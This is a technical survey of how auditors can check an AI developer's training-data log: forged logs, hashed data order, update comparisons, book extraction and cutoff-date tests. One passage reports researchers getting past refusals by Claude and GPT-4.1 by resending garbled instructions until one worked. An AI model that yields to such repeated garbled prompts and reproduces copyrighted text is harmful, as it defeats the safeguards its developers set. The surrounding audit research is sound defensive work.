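Retraining can show that the logged data explain the weights, but different data might explain them equally well. A developer forges a log when it keeps the true checkpoints and replaces some of the listed data with other data that would have produced nearly the same updates. In the notation of Thudi and colleagues, let g(w, x) be the weights that result from training on batch x, starting from weights w. A dataset D′ forges D with error ε if, at every step i, it contains a batch x′ such that

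‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, x′)‖ ≤ ε.

An auditor whose threshold is ε or higher would accept the forged log at every step.

Thudi and colleagues prove that such datasets exist, assuming that the developer can choose any batch size and draw as many records as it likes from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, for every ε above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely separate dataset can forge. This is possible because an ordinary training step uses the average gradient of the batch, and averages over large random batches differ very little. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical difference between two such averages.

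They conclude that checkpoints and a list of data alone can't prove that a developer left a record out of training. The developer would also have to prove that it used a training procedure that rules out forgery. The argument seems sound, but the theorem doesn't show that a developer could forge a particular log in practice, because real batches have a limited size. It also assumes that both datasets come from the same source, so it gives no reason to think that news articles could replace repair manuals.

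*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) claims that when a membership test correctly identifies a training record, the developer can plausibly refute the result by forging a log that omits the record. On image classifiers, the paper reports valid refutations for at least 98.8% of the training records in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, which are records very unlike the rest of the data.

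If the Herald showed that the weekly model had trained on its ferry story, the developer might respond with a forged log that replaces the story with another article. The forged log would pass only if the auditor's threshold were loose enough, and passing would show only that the checkpoints are compatible with both accounts. It would not be evidence that the model had never trained on the story.

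### How closely a forged log has to match

Baluta and colleagues reply that the auditor should accept no error. Training is deterministic with the original random seeds, software and hardware, so rerunning it from an accurate log should reproduce the saved checkpoints exactly. They proved that existing forging methods can't produce a false log that does this.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue that a threshold of zero is unrealistic when the auditor lacks the original hardware. They got zero error when they repeated training on the same graphics processor with deterministic settings, but the same settings on a different processor gave an error of about 10⁻⁶. They therefore compared the errors from forging with those from honest repetition, using four small models with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters.

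With standard 32-bit numbers, honest errors on the same processor were no larger than about 10⁻⁶. Forging a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error for the same model, so an auditor who had measured the honest errors would easily have rejected the forged logs. With bfloat16, a less precise number format common in language model training, honest errors were larger and the ratio fell to about 100.

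Replacing a single record in a batch was harder to detect. The errors ranged from about ten times the honest noise to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the record and the stage of training. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, they were sometimes no larger than honest noise. Forging worked best on records that already had a low loss, since these barely affect the update, which fits Kong and colleagues' failure on outliers. But a developer has to replace a record at every step where the model trained on it, and one badly matched step is enough to expose the forgery.

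Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed auditor can detect existing forged logs. This seems right for logs that replace a lot of data, but less certain for one ordinary record in a language model's log. None of these forging experiments used a large language model. In the GPT-2 run, a 500-token article would make up about 0.1% of a batch, and the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so noise from honest training could accumulate between them.

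The threshold can also be too strict. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on one type of processor and adopts that as the limit. An honest developer that trained on another type might have an error of 10⁻⁶ and fail. The auditor should therefore measure how much error the difference between the two processor types causes in honest training before judging any log.

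### Fixing the data order with a hash

Choi and colleagues prevent forging by taking away the developer's control over the order of the data. The developer computes a hash, H, of every record, which would change completely if one character of the record changed. It then joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

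where ∘ means joining end to end and s_rand is the chosen number, which allows the developer to run several experiments on the same data. The seed s then determines both the random starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the data.

If the developer later replaces the Herald's story in the log with another article, the seed changes, and so does the order of the records. The false log then places most records in the wrong segments, and the checkpoints no longer match it. It is also difficult to invent data that would push the weights in a chosen direction, because the developer has to choose all the data before it knows what the weights will be at any later step.

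The auditor can check the log's order without retraining. For each checkpoint, the auditor finds the median jump in memorisation among records from the whole training set. A record from the listed segment has a 50% chance of being above that median if the log's order is wrong, and a higher chance if it is right. Suppose 560 of 1,000 records sampled from the segment are above the median. If the order were wrong, a count at least that high would occur about once in 12,000 times. The auditor can combine the evidence from all the checkpoints.

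The developer can also use the same seed to choose a held-out set, by leaving the last records in the random order out of training. These records match the logged data in date, style and source. Many membership tests are unreliable because their held-out data differs from the training data in these ways.

This method can establish uniqueness but does not rule out omissions. A developer could prepare two datasets, put each in its own correct order, alternate between their batches during training, and log only one of the datasets. Choi and colleagues treat this as an addition of data, which the auditor would have to detect by retraining. The developer also has to know the data before training on it, so the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning or fully online training. It can work batch by batch, as long as each batch is large enough that the developer can't search through its possible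 orders, which matters for a model with frequent small updates.

### Recording every update during training

Newer systems record much more than occasional checkpoints. The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data batch. Each entry depends on the one before it, so the developer can't edit an old entry without breaking the chain. After the developer commits to an update, the system may randomly select it and repeat it immediately. In the paper's experiments, the system repeated about 1% of updates.

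The fingerprints leave no gap between entries in which to hide extra training. A developer with unlogged data has to falsify the entries for the updates that used it, and each false entry has about a 1% chance of a check. The chance of catching at least one of k false entries is therefore about

1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 1% for one, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system detected added, skipped and substituted data at almost exactly the predicted rates. It was close to certain to detect additions as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour. The statistical tests of Choi and colleagues, run for comparison, rarely detected additions.

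A single patient's file that the developer used in one update would still escape detection 99% of the time. But if the record is honest, an auditor can search it for any candidate text and determine for certain whether the developer used that exact text, which a membership test can't do. The search could still miss a reworded copy.

Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The low overhead depends on a trusted program that runs beside the developer's own software and signs the record. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. This assumption is the weakest part of the system, because a developer with full control of the machine has a strong reason to try.

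### Repeating training exactly on different hardware

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the last digits, and different processors use different orders. The computing company Gensyn removed this variation by fixing the order of every calculation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that the company trained this way. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps on an ordinary computer and get the same weights, down to the last bit.

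The auditor can then set the threshold at zero without owning the developer's hardware, which answers Suliman and colleagues' main objection to Baluta and colleagues. A forged batch would have to produce exactly the same update, because small errors in the weights could no longer be dismissed as noise. Suliman and colleagues found that, for fully connected neural networks, infinitely many batches may give the same gradient if records can contain any numbers. They conjecture that finding such a batch made of valid records may be computationally infeasible.

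Training this way is slower. On the six machines that Gensyn used, with eight processors each, an optimised version of ordinary training was about five times as fast. Gensyn's run took 29.5 days. Partly because training was slower, the model was trained on about a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and did worse on benchmarks.

Exact repetition also doesn't remove the need for sampling. A step used about 4.7 million tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to repeat on one of the training processors, so repeating all of the roughly 85,000 steps on one processor would take more than two years. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many volunteers. Until they have checked every step, an omission could remain in the rest. Gensyn also published all the data, code and checkpoints, which few commercial developers would agree to do.

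### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could replace both the sampling and the disclosure. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes its data without revealing them. It later publishes a proof that the weights resulted from training correctly on those data. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the training, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

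The difficulty is the computation needed to produce the proof. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes how earlier systems developed. An early one covered linear models and shallow networks, and proved only a random sample of steps. Later, zkDL could prove training for image networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA extended such proofs to language models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar proof for small added components. The proof fails if the developer uses a record outside the permitted data, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting. It could confirm the log of a fine-tuning stage, but it wouldn't cover pretraining.

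| Method | What the auditor can check | Scale of the experiments | Main cost or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | All segments by sampled losses, some by retraining | Up to 1 billion parameters; simulated cheating mainly at 124 million | 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining |
| *ReplayAudit* | Selected intervals of fine-tuning | Prototype at 7 billion parameters | Repeating the selected intervals |
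| Liu and Sharma | A record of every update, with 1% repeated | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time and a trusted program |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step, exactly | 1.6 billion parameters | About five times the cost of ordinary training |

Some proofs need less computation because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves facts about a finished model, such as its loss on texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof doesn't cover training, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long training took. It can't check a log directly, but it might let an auditor run loss-based membership tests on a secret model and be sure that the developer reported the losses honestly.

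A proof of training also doesn't show whether the committed data include a particular record. Siddharth Sharma's master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), addresses this with the example of a bank that suspects another company of training on its stolen customer records. The protocol combines a proof of training with a cryptographic check of whether each training record is in the bank's collection, and the auditor sees neither dataset. In the tests, it identified every record from the bank and no others.

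The models in those tests were linear and logistic regressions with at most 23 input features, and producing a proof took up to about three seconds per training step. The protocol also uses one commitment for the training proof and another for the comparison with the bank's records, without proving that both contain the same data. A dishonest company could therefore train on the bank's records and present different data for the comparison.

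Even a complete proof would not rule out one form of forging. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a way to prove that a developer has removed data from a model, considers a developer that actually trains on permitted records chosen to imitate the effect of forbidden ones. The log would be true, and every update would follow from the listed data, but the forbidden records would still have shaped the model because the developer chose substitutes to match them.

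## Auditing a model that is updated again and again

Each update gives the auditor two versions of the weekly model, the newer one trained on an additional batch of 20,000 documents. Comparing them is like comparing two checkpoints from a single training run, except that this run never ends and the software chooses the data as it goes. The auditor therefore has to decide when to test and which old versions to keep.

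### The version before an update as a reference

Let Wₖ₋₁ be the version before the update in week k, and Wₖ the version after it. The difference score of a candidate x is

s(x) = ℓ(x, Wₖ₋₁) − ℓ(x, Wₖ),

where ℓ is the loss. A positive score means that the loss fell. If the loss on the Herald's ferry story goes from 2.60 to 2.40, the score is 0.20. Like the jump in memorisation between checkpoints, the score stays close to zero for predictable text that the model didn't train on, such as a cookie notice.

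The older version gives this particular model's loss on the story before the update, whereas LiRA needs many reference models to estimate something similar. But the older version hasn't trained on the rest of the week's batch either. If forty of those documents are about the ferry accident, the loss on the Herald's story will probably fall even if the model never trained on that story.

The auditor can allow for the general effect of the update by scoring documents that the software selected that week but the auditor randomly withheld. Suppose their losses fall by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A fall of 0.20 is then 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and about 7% of the withheld documents would show a fall at least that large. This doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates, because a typical withheld document won't have forty of them in the batch.

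A low score also doesn't rule out that the model trained on the story in an earlier week. If the model trained on it in March and again in June, the June update may barely lower the loss because it was already low.

### Early work on model updates

Comparing two versions of a model to learn about its training data is a method from privacy research. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) examines what someone could learn about new training data this way. Its differential score adds up the increase in the probability of each token in a phrase, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5.

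In one test, researchers trained a small language model on Reddit comments, then retrained it with newsgroup messages about the Middle East added. They searched for the continuations of "Turkey" whose probability had risen most, and "Turkey searched an American plane" came second. That phrase occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the retrained model didn't find it in the top 10,000 results.

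Some phrases scored highly without being in the new data. One was "Saudi troops surrounded village", but the messages did contain "troops surrounded village after" 12 times. As with other membership tests, a rise in probability may come from similar wording instead of the exact text.

The researchers also planted a phrase in the new data and updated the model in different ways. The table gives the phrase's differential score when the update also included ordinary text equal in size to the original training data.

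| Share of tokens from the planted phrase | Retrained from scratch | Continued training | Continued training, then more training on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.04 | 3.27 | 0.26 |

Continued training, the method used to update the weekly model, left a stronger trace than retraining from scratch. The results in the last column are less favorable for a late audit.

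Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, use averages to explain why access to a second version of a model helps. Suppose 80 numbers average 50, and after 20 more arrive, all 100 average 51. The new numbers must average (5,100 − 4,000)/20, or 55. Someone who knows both averages can look for a new number's effect among 20 numbers, while someone who knows only the final average has to look among all 100.

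They tested the idea on classifiers, not on models that generate text. One classifier sorted pictures of clothing and was first trained on 1,000 of them. When an update used ten new pictures, the best test using both the old and new versions correctly labeled 79% of candidates as members or non-members, compared with 52% for the best test using only the new version. Half the candidates were members, so guessing would get 50%. When the update used 320 new pictures, accuracy with both versions fell to 70%. On a classifier of film reviews, comparing versions raised accuracy from 50% to 63%.

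The auditor should keep each record's numerical loss under every version of the model, because the losses contain the extra information gained from having more than one version. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, knowing only whether each version classified a record correctly gives no advantage over knowing this for the new version alone.

It is less clear how to combine the losses from before and after an update. Jagielski and colleagues considered a model consisting of a single point that takes one training step of size η towards a record. If the loss is the squared distance between the point and the record, the step multiplies the loss by (1 − 2η)². If the loss is the plain distance, the step reduces it by η. The natural test is therefore the ratio of the two losses for squared distance and their difference for plain distance. In the experiments, the ratio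 usually did better. An auditor can try both tests on logged and withheld documents from one week, then use the better one on the next week's documents.

### What has followed

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, derive the best possible test for a sequence of averages. If μₜ is the average of all the data after t equal batches, the average of batch t alone is

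tμₜ − (t − 1)μₜ₋₁.

When the auditor knows which batch a record might have entered, all the evidence is in the averages just before and just after that batch. Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property. The test's power depends on the size of the batch and how unusual the record is, but not on how many batches came before or after. A test that uses only the final average gets weaker as data accumulate.

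The proof covers averages of normally distributed data. To apply the idea to neural networks, Michel and colleagues assume that the average gradient of a batch is roughly normal. Their test compares the change in the weights with the candidate's gradient. On a simple image classifier trained with differential privacy, this test gave stronger evidence than comparing losses from the same two versions. An auditor who has the weights should therefore probably use them.

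This test is easier to run on logged data, because each log entry gives the week of training. For a suspected omission, the auditor may have to check every week of training. If each comparison has a false positive rate of 0.1%, fifty independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 5% of the time. Keeping the overall rate at 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.002% for each week, which makes the test less likely to detect a real omission.

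In *Timing is Everything*, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct a record's whole history in the training data, including any removals. Comparing each neighbouring pair of model versions separately can produce impossible histories, in which a record leaves the training data before it enters. Their method trains a small neural network that uses the outputs of all the versions at once. They report that it did much better than earlier methods on language and image models. For the weekly model, it might help check a developer's claim in the log that it later removed the Herald's story and its effects.

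### Why new data are easier to detect

Some of the advantage comes from updates being small. After fifty weeks, a document is one of a million in the weekly model's full training data but one of 20,000 in its own update. Membership inference also works better on fine-tuned models because developers often repeat the data, and according to Du and colleagues this includes the human preference data used to teach a model which answers people like. They also report that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, exposes less than full fine-tuning. If the weekly model uses LoRA or trains on each document only once, the signal will probably be weaker than in most fine-tuning experiments.

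Hayes and colleagues found that even when a model with 140 million parameters trained on each record only once, LiRA tended to identify records from later batches more reliably than those from earlier ones. But the chance of a correct identification varied by more than 15% among records in the same batch. Longer records were also often easier to identify.

Training data on new subjects may be easier to detect than data on familiar ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate animals from vehicles, then updated it with a different mix of animals and vehicles. When the update moved from cats to birds and from aeroplanes to cars, the accuracy of their ratio test rose from 56% for a slight shift to 69% for a complete one. It fell from 69% to 56% when the update moved from cats to dogs and from cars to lorries. The candidates the model hadn't trained on came from the same shifted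 mix, so the test wasn't just detecting the change of subject. If this carries over to language models, a model usually updated with news would show a week of unlogged repair manuals more clearly than an unlogged week of news.

### How later updates hide the evidence

In the experiment with planted phrases, one more stage of training on other text reduced the score from 3.27 to 0.26, so an auditor who waits can lose much of the evidence. That stage was as large as the one containing the phrase, so the result doesn't show how quickly a model forgets under weekly updates.

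Suppose that, straight after an update, the average score of the new documents is d standard deviations above that of the withheld ones, and that each later update removes a share f of this gap. After w weeks the gap is d(1 − f)ʷ. The expected z, the number of standard errors between the two averages, shrinks in proportion. Since z grows only with the square root of the number of records, the number needed for the same z grows by a factor of

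1 / (1 − f)²ʷ.

The table assumes a d of 0.18, as in the earlier dataset inference example, and an f of 10%.

| Weeks since the update | Expected z with 1,000 records on each side | Records needed on each side for a z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2,300 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 15,500 |
| 26 | 0.3 | 240,000 |

After half a year, the auditor would need twelve times as many documents as the week's log contains. The 10% is only an illustration, and the real rate may vary with the learning rate and the subject. An auditor can measure it by testing the same logged and withheld documents every week.

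An auditor who saved the model before and after a March update can compare the two versions in September and still expect a z of 4, because later updates don't change the saved weights.

### Which versions to keep

The safest policy is to keep every version for as long as anyone might dispute the log. A year of updates means 53 versions, or about 106 gigabytes for a model with 1 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. Storing them costs very little compared with training. Repeating an update also requires the optimizer's internal values, which take up more space.

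If the auditor keeps only every fourth version, each comparison covers 80,000 documents. The model will have been updated three more times since it trained on documents from the first of those four weeks, and the comparison won't show which week a document came from. Keeping pairs of neighbouring versions is better. The versions from weeks 11 and 12 allow a full-strength test of week 12, while those from weeks 8 and 12 allow only a weaker test of weeks 9 to 12. The auditor should choose the pairs at random after the updates, because otherwise the developer could do its unlogged training in weeks that won't be tested.

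Even if the auditor receives a version of the model every week, a developer could hide an omission from the log by training on pirated novels on Monday and logged documents for the rest of the week. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest the same method, training on public text after private text and releasing only the final version, as a possible way to protect privacy. Fu and colleagues point out that if a record enters and leaves the training data between two versions, no test of those versions' outputs can reveal it. The auditor can make the omission harder to hide by requiring extra versions at random times during the week, and by using segment retraining to check whether the logged documents account for the whole change in the model.

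An auditor who works through the developer's interface may not be able to keep any version of the model. Some companies offer several dated versions at once, but they can withdraw them. The auditor should therefore record the token probabilities for a fixed set of candidates, canaries and withheld documents after each update. These records won't help with a document that nobody suspects until after the old version is withdrawn.

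### Text that the system generates

Suppose the weekly model rewrites the Herald's story as ten questions and answers, and is then trained on those instead of the story. A log that lists the ten new texts is accurate, but it doesn't show that they came from the Herald's story. A membership test of the original story may find nothing, because rewording generally weakens these tests, as Ertan and colleagues found. The log therefore needs to include the source documents, instructions, and model version used to write each text.

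A plain loss test is especially misleading here because a model usually has a low loss on text it wrote, whether or not it later trained on that text. Comparing the loss between versions removes much of this error, but if the previous version wrote the text, its loss may already be so low that training on the text barely reduces it.

The auditor can also check whether a given version of the model wrote a text. When a model samples each token from its own probabilities, its expected loss on that token equals the entropy at that position, so its average loss over a long text should be close to the average entropy. Suppose a 1,000-token text has an average entropy of 0.80, and the gap between loss and entropy has a standard deviation of 1.0 per token. The standard error of the average gap is then 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If the average loss is 1.00, it is more than six standard errors too high,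 and the version named in the log probably didn't write the text as the log describes.

This check could catch a developer that logged a pirated novel as generated text. The auditor needs the exact instructions and sampling settings, because many systems favour likelier tokens, which changes the expected loss. If the software generated ten drafts and kept the most predictable one, correctly logged text could fail the check, so the log should include the rejected drafts.

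### Data that reinforcement learning creates

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are part of the training data, but they don't exist until training starts.

This rules out the hashed data order of Proof-of-Training-Data. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't cover online or reinforcement learning, and leave a defence for the online setting to future work. The hashed order still works for successive batches if each batch exists before training on it starts. The weekly model's software could gather each week's 20,000 documents, compute a new seed from them, and train in the order the seed determines.

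In the batch version, the order test can only place a document in a segment, so the developer must save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data. If the developer saved only one version a week, the weekly model would have a single segment and no order to check.

Each batch must also be large. If a model trained on 20 documents at a time, with a checkpoint halfway, there would be only 184,756 ways to split them in half. A developer that replaced one document in the log could try different values of the random number in the seed until the false log gave the right split. With 20,000 documents, there would be too many possible splits for this search to succeed.

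For reinforcement learning, the developer could still commit in advance to the tasks and the scoring program, so that it couldn't change them later. It couldn't commit to the attempts, because the model generates them during training, so the log would have to record every attempt, its score, and the model version that produced it. The auditor could then check the attempts against that version's entropy and repeat the training on the recorded attempts. Regenerating the attempts would be unreliable, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it.

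The difference score also needs adjusting. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt y pushes the weights in the direction

A ∇log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of the attempt and A is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two attempts receive rewards of 1 and 0, so A is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. Training should lower the loss on the better attempt and raise it on the worse one. The average difference score could be close to zero even though the model trained on both. The auditor should therefore multiply each score by A before averaging. Preference data are simpler to audit because the developer usually has the pairs of preferred and rejected answers before training, but the rejected answers need the same change of sign.

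### A log written by the system under audit

The same software selects the weekly model's documents, trains the model on them, writes the log and saves the versions, so a single fault could corrupt all of these records in the same way. For instance, if the software misidentifies a batch, it might archive and log the wrong documents, and the auditor would find that the log and the archive agree.

Some of the evidence therefore has to come from outside the software's control. The auditor should supply the random numbers that decide which documents to withhold and when to save extra versions. The software should send the auditor a hash of each batch before training and a hash of each version as soon as it saves it, so that nobody can replace them later without being detected. A network operator's list of fetched pages would provide a separate check on the sources. Checking what happened between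 two saved versions still requires segment retraining or a trusted program that records every update.

Zanella-Béguelin et al., Jagielski et al. and Choi et al. tested their methods on research models whose training data they knew, not on a deployed system that chooses its own data and writes its own log. The weekly model's auditor therefore can't assume the same error rates, and would have to measure them with withheld documents and canaries, then repeat the measurement as the model changes.

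## Looking for unlogged data that nobody has named

An auditor can have good reason to doubt a log without knowing what is missing from it. For example, retraining a segment from the weekly model's log might fail to reproduce the saved checkpoint, or the model might answer questions about repairing machinery much better than the auditor would expect from the logged documents. Canaries and natural identifiers help only if the missing sources contain them. Otherwise, the auditor has to find candidate data before testing whether the model was trained on it.

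The table lists the main ways to look for unlogged data that nobody has named. Some lead to a particular record, some only to a topic, and others only to an anomaly, a sign that something is missing with little indication of what.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Running membership tests on a large outside collection | Token probabilities | A record, but almost always the wrong one |
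| Giving the model the openings of known works | Text output | A record, or a near-duplicate of it |
| Sampling text from the model and searching the log for it | Control over the exact prompt | An anomaly, or a record if the text turns up elsewhere |
| Asking about events after the last logged date | Text output | An anomaly with an approximate date |
| Matching documents to the change in the weights | Weights before and after training | At best a topic |
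| Comparing internal activity before and after training | Weights before and after training | A topic |

### Why screening produces so many false positives

Testing everything produces mostly false positives when omissions are rare. Suppose the auditor runs a membership test on 1,000,000 web pages, and the weekly model secretly trained on 1,000 of them. With 3% power at a 1% false positive rate, the test flags 30 of those 1,000 pages and 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only one flagged page in 334 is a real omission. Most of the tests that Wang and colleagues tried on Pythia did worse.

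A second test could shorten the list. A positive result multiplies the odds that a page is an omission by the test's power divided by its false positive rate. The first test triples these odds, from 1:999 to 1:333. For half of the final list to be real omissions, the odds must reach 1:1, so the second test's power must be 333 times its false positive rate.

| Second test | Real omissions left | False positives left | Share of the list that is real |
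|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 9,990 | 0.3% |
| 3% power at 1% false positives | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 33.3% power at 0.1% false positives | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 60% power at 0.02% false positives | 18 | 2 | 90% |

The last row would show that the log is incomplete but give little indication of how much is missing, because the two tests together find only 18 of the 1,000 omissions.

These figures assume that the two tests make independent errors. Two tests based on loss would make many of the same errors, since both tend to flag the same predictable pages. Near-duplicates of logged pages also cause shared errors. If 500 of the 9,990 false positives closely resemble logged pages, and the second test flags all of them, the final list will contain at least 500 false positives however strict the second test is supposed to be. The auditor should remove such pages by searching the log before running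 the second test.

Taking only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem either. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were members, but so were half of the records in the whole pool, so a score that high was only about 2.5 times as common among members as among non-members. If one record in 1,000 had been a member, as in the example above, only about one in 400 of the top-scoring records would have been.

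Grouping the results by source can make omitted data much easier to find. Suppose the million pages come from 1,000 websites with 1,000 pages each, and all the omitted pages come from one site. The test would flag about 30 pages on that site and about 10 on each of the others. A site with no omitted pages would have 30 or more flagged by chance less than once in a million times. The auditor can therefore identify the site as a possible source of unlogged data, even though no single page stands out. But this works only if the false positive rate is about the same on every site, and it doesn't help if the developer took one page from each site.

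### Extracting known works

If a model recites a long, unpredictable passage, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the passage. As a second test, though, extraction would probably confirm none of the 30 omissions that the first test flagged, if the weekly model behaved like the one Hayes and colleagues studied. They found no correlation between the records that LiRA could identify and those they could extract. Even the easiest of the 713 members to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

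That was a small model trained once on ordinary web pages. Large models can memorise famous books much more thoroughly, so extraction is more useful as a separate way of screening. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, split 100-token passages in half and calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce the other 50 exactly:

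p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. To reach that, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% (a geometric mean). At 50% per token, p would be less than one in a trillion. The calculation takes one pass through the model for each passage, so nobody has to generate thousands of samples.

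They moved this window through each book about ten characters at a time, giving roughly 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The experiment covered 14 models with published weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984*. Given the first few words of the first *Harry Potter* book, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the rest.

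Several language models are known to have trained on Books3, so these results also show that a failed extraction is weak evidence that a book was not in the training data. But an auditor who extracted most of a novel from the weekly model and found no edition of it in the log would have good evidence of an omission.

The method also works to some extent on commercial models that return only text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and kept asking for more. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

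The Claude and GPT models refused at first, so Ahmed and colleagues sent randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A low extraction figure may therefore reflect a model's safeguards rather than its training data. An auditor with the developer's cooperation could ask for a version of the model without safeguards.

The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. The success rate is presumably lower for obscure books.

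An auditor needs only the opening of each work to start, so a library catalogue with 50,000 first sentences could supply that many candidates. This method would suit an auditor who suspects that the developer used pirated books but doesn't know which ones. It wouldn't find private messages, because no catalogue lists their opening words.

### Sampling text without a candidate

Researchers can also sample text from a model without giving it the beginning of any passage. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. The model's developers had published its training data, which let Barbero and colleagues compare the samples with the 939,000 examples used in one stage of its fine-tuning.

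Many samples were nearly the same as a training example, but Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have undercounted the extracted data by a factor of at least ten. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question with its correct answer and explanation but changed the incorrect answer options. Character matching gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorised text. The similarity was 0.99 when measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning.

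An auditor who samples the weekly model in this way and searches the log for exact matches would therefore report many omissions that aren't real. Searching by embedding would avoid some of these errors, but it could also hide a real omission, because two arithmetic questions from different textbooks may have very similar embeddings. The auditor should read the closest matches before deciding that the log accounts for a sample.

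A sample that matches nothing in the log may be new text that the model composed. For a fine-tuning stage, the auditor can estimate how often this happens by retraining a model on the logged data. If 20% of the weekly model's samples match nothing in the log, compared with 12% of the retrained model's, the difference suggests missing data but doesn't show which samples came from it. To identify a missing record, the auditor has to find the sampled text somewhere else, such as a public dataset that the log doesn't list.

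The method requires control over the markers, which companies don't normally give to people who use a model through their interface. For this reason, Barbero and colleagues studied only open models.

### Asking about events after the last logged date

A model can't learn the outcome of an unpredictable event from data that predate the event. Suppose the log says that the weekly model's training stopped on 30 June, and in September the auditor asks the model, without web search, about 50 events from July. If someone without later information would have a 2% chance of guessing each answer correctly, five or more correct answers would occur by chance in about one of every 300 such tests. Such a result would suggest that the developer used later data without logging it, or recorded the wrong dates.

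Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, a set of questions that could serve this purpose. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, discarding those whose answers were easy to predict. They scored every model's answers and used a statistical method to find the dates at which accuracy dropped sharply.

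A model's own statement about its training dates is no substitute for a test. Grok-4's accuracy dropped in late 2024, which fits its developer's declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model's own answer was November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy dropped in September 2023, while its declared cutoff was July 2024 and its own answer was September 2021.

The gap for GPT-OSS-120B doesn't show that the declared date was wrong, because the developer may have used only a little data from 2024, or the model may not have retained much of it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on facts that change over time, such as who holds a title. Models without chat training gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. For 81% of the prompts, they gave an answer that had once been correct. A model's failure to answer questions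 about July is therefore very weak evidence that the developer used no data from July.

Refusals make a negative result even weaker evidence. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after a stated date, even questions the models could answer. Pęzik and colleagues found two drops for Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024, and the share of questions it refused rose from 29% to 47% and then to 95%. An auditor with access to token probabilities can still test for knowledge behind a refusal by checking whether the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than plausible wrong ones.

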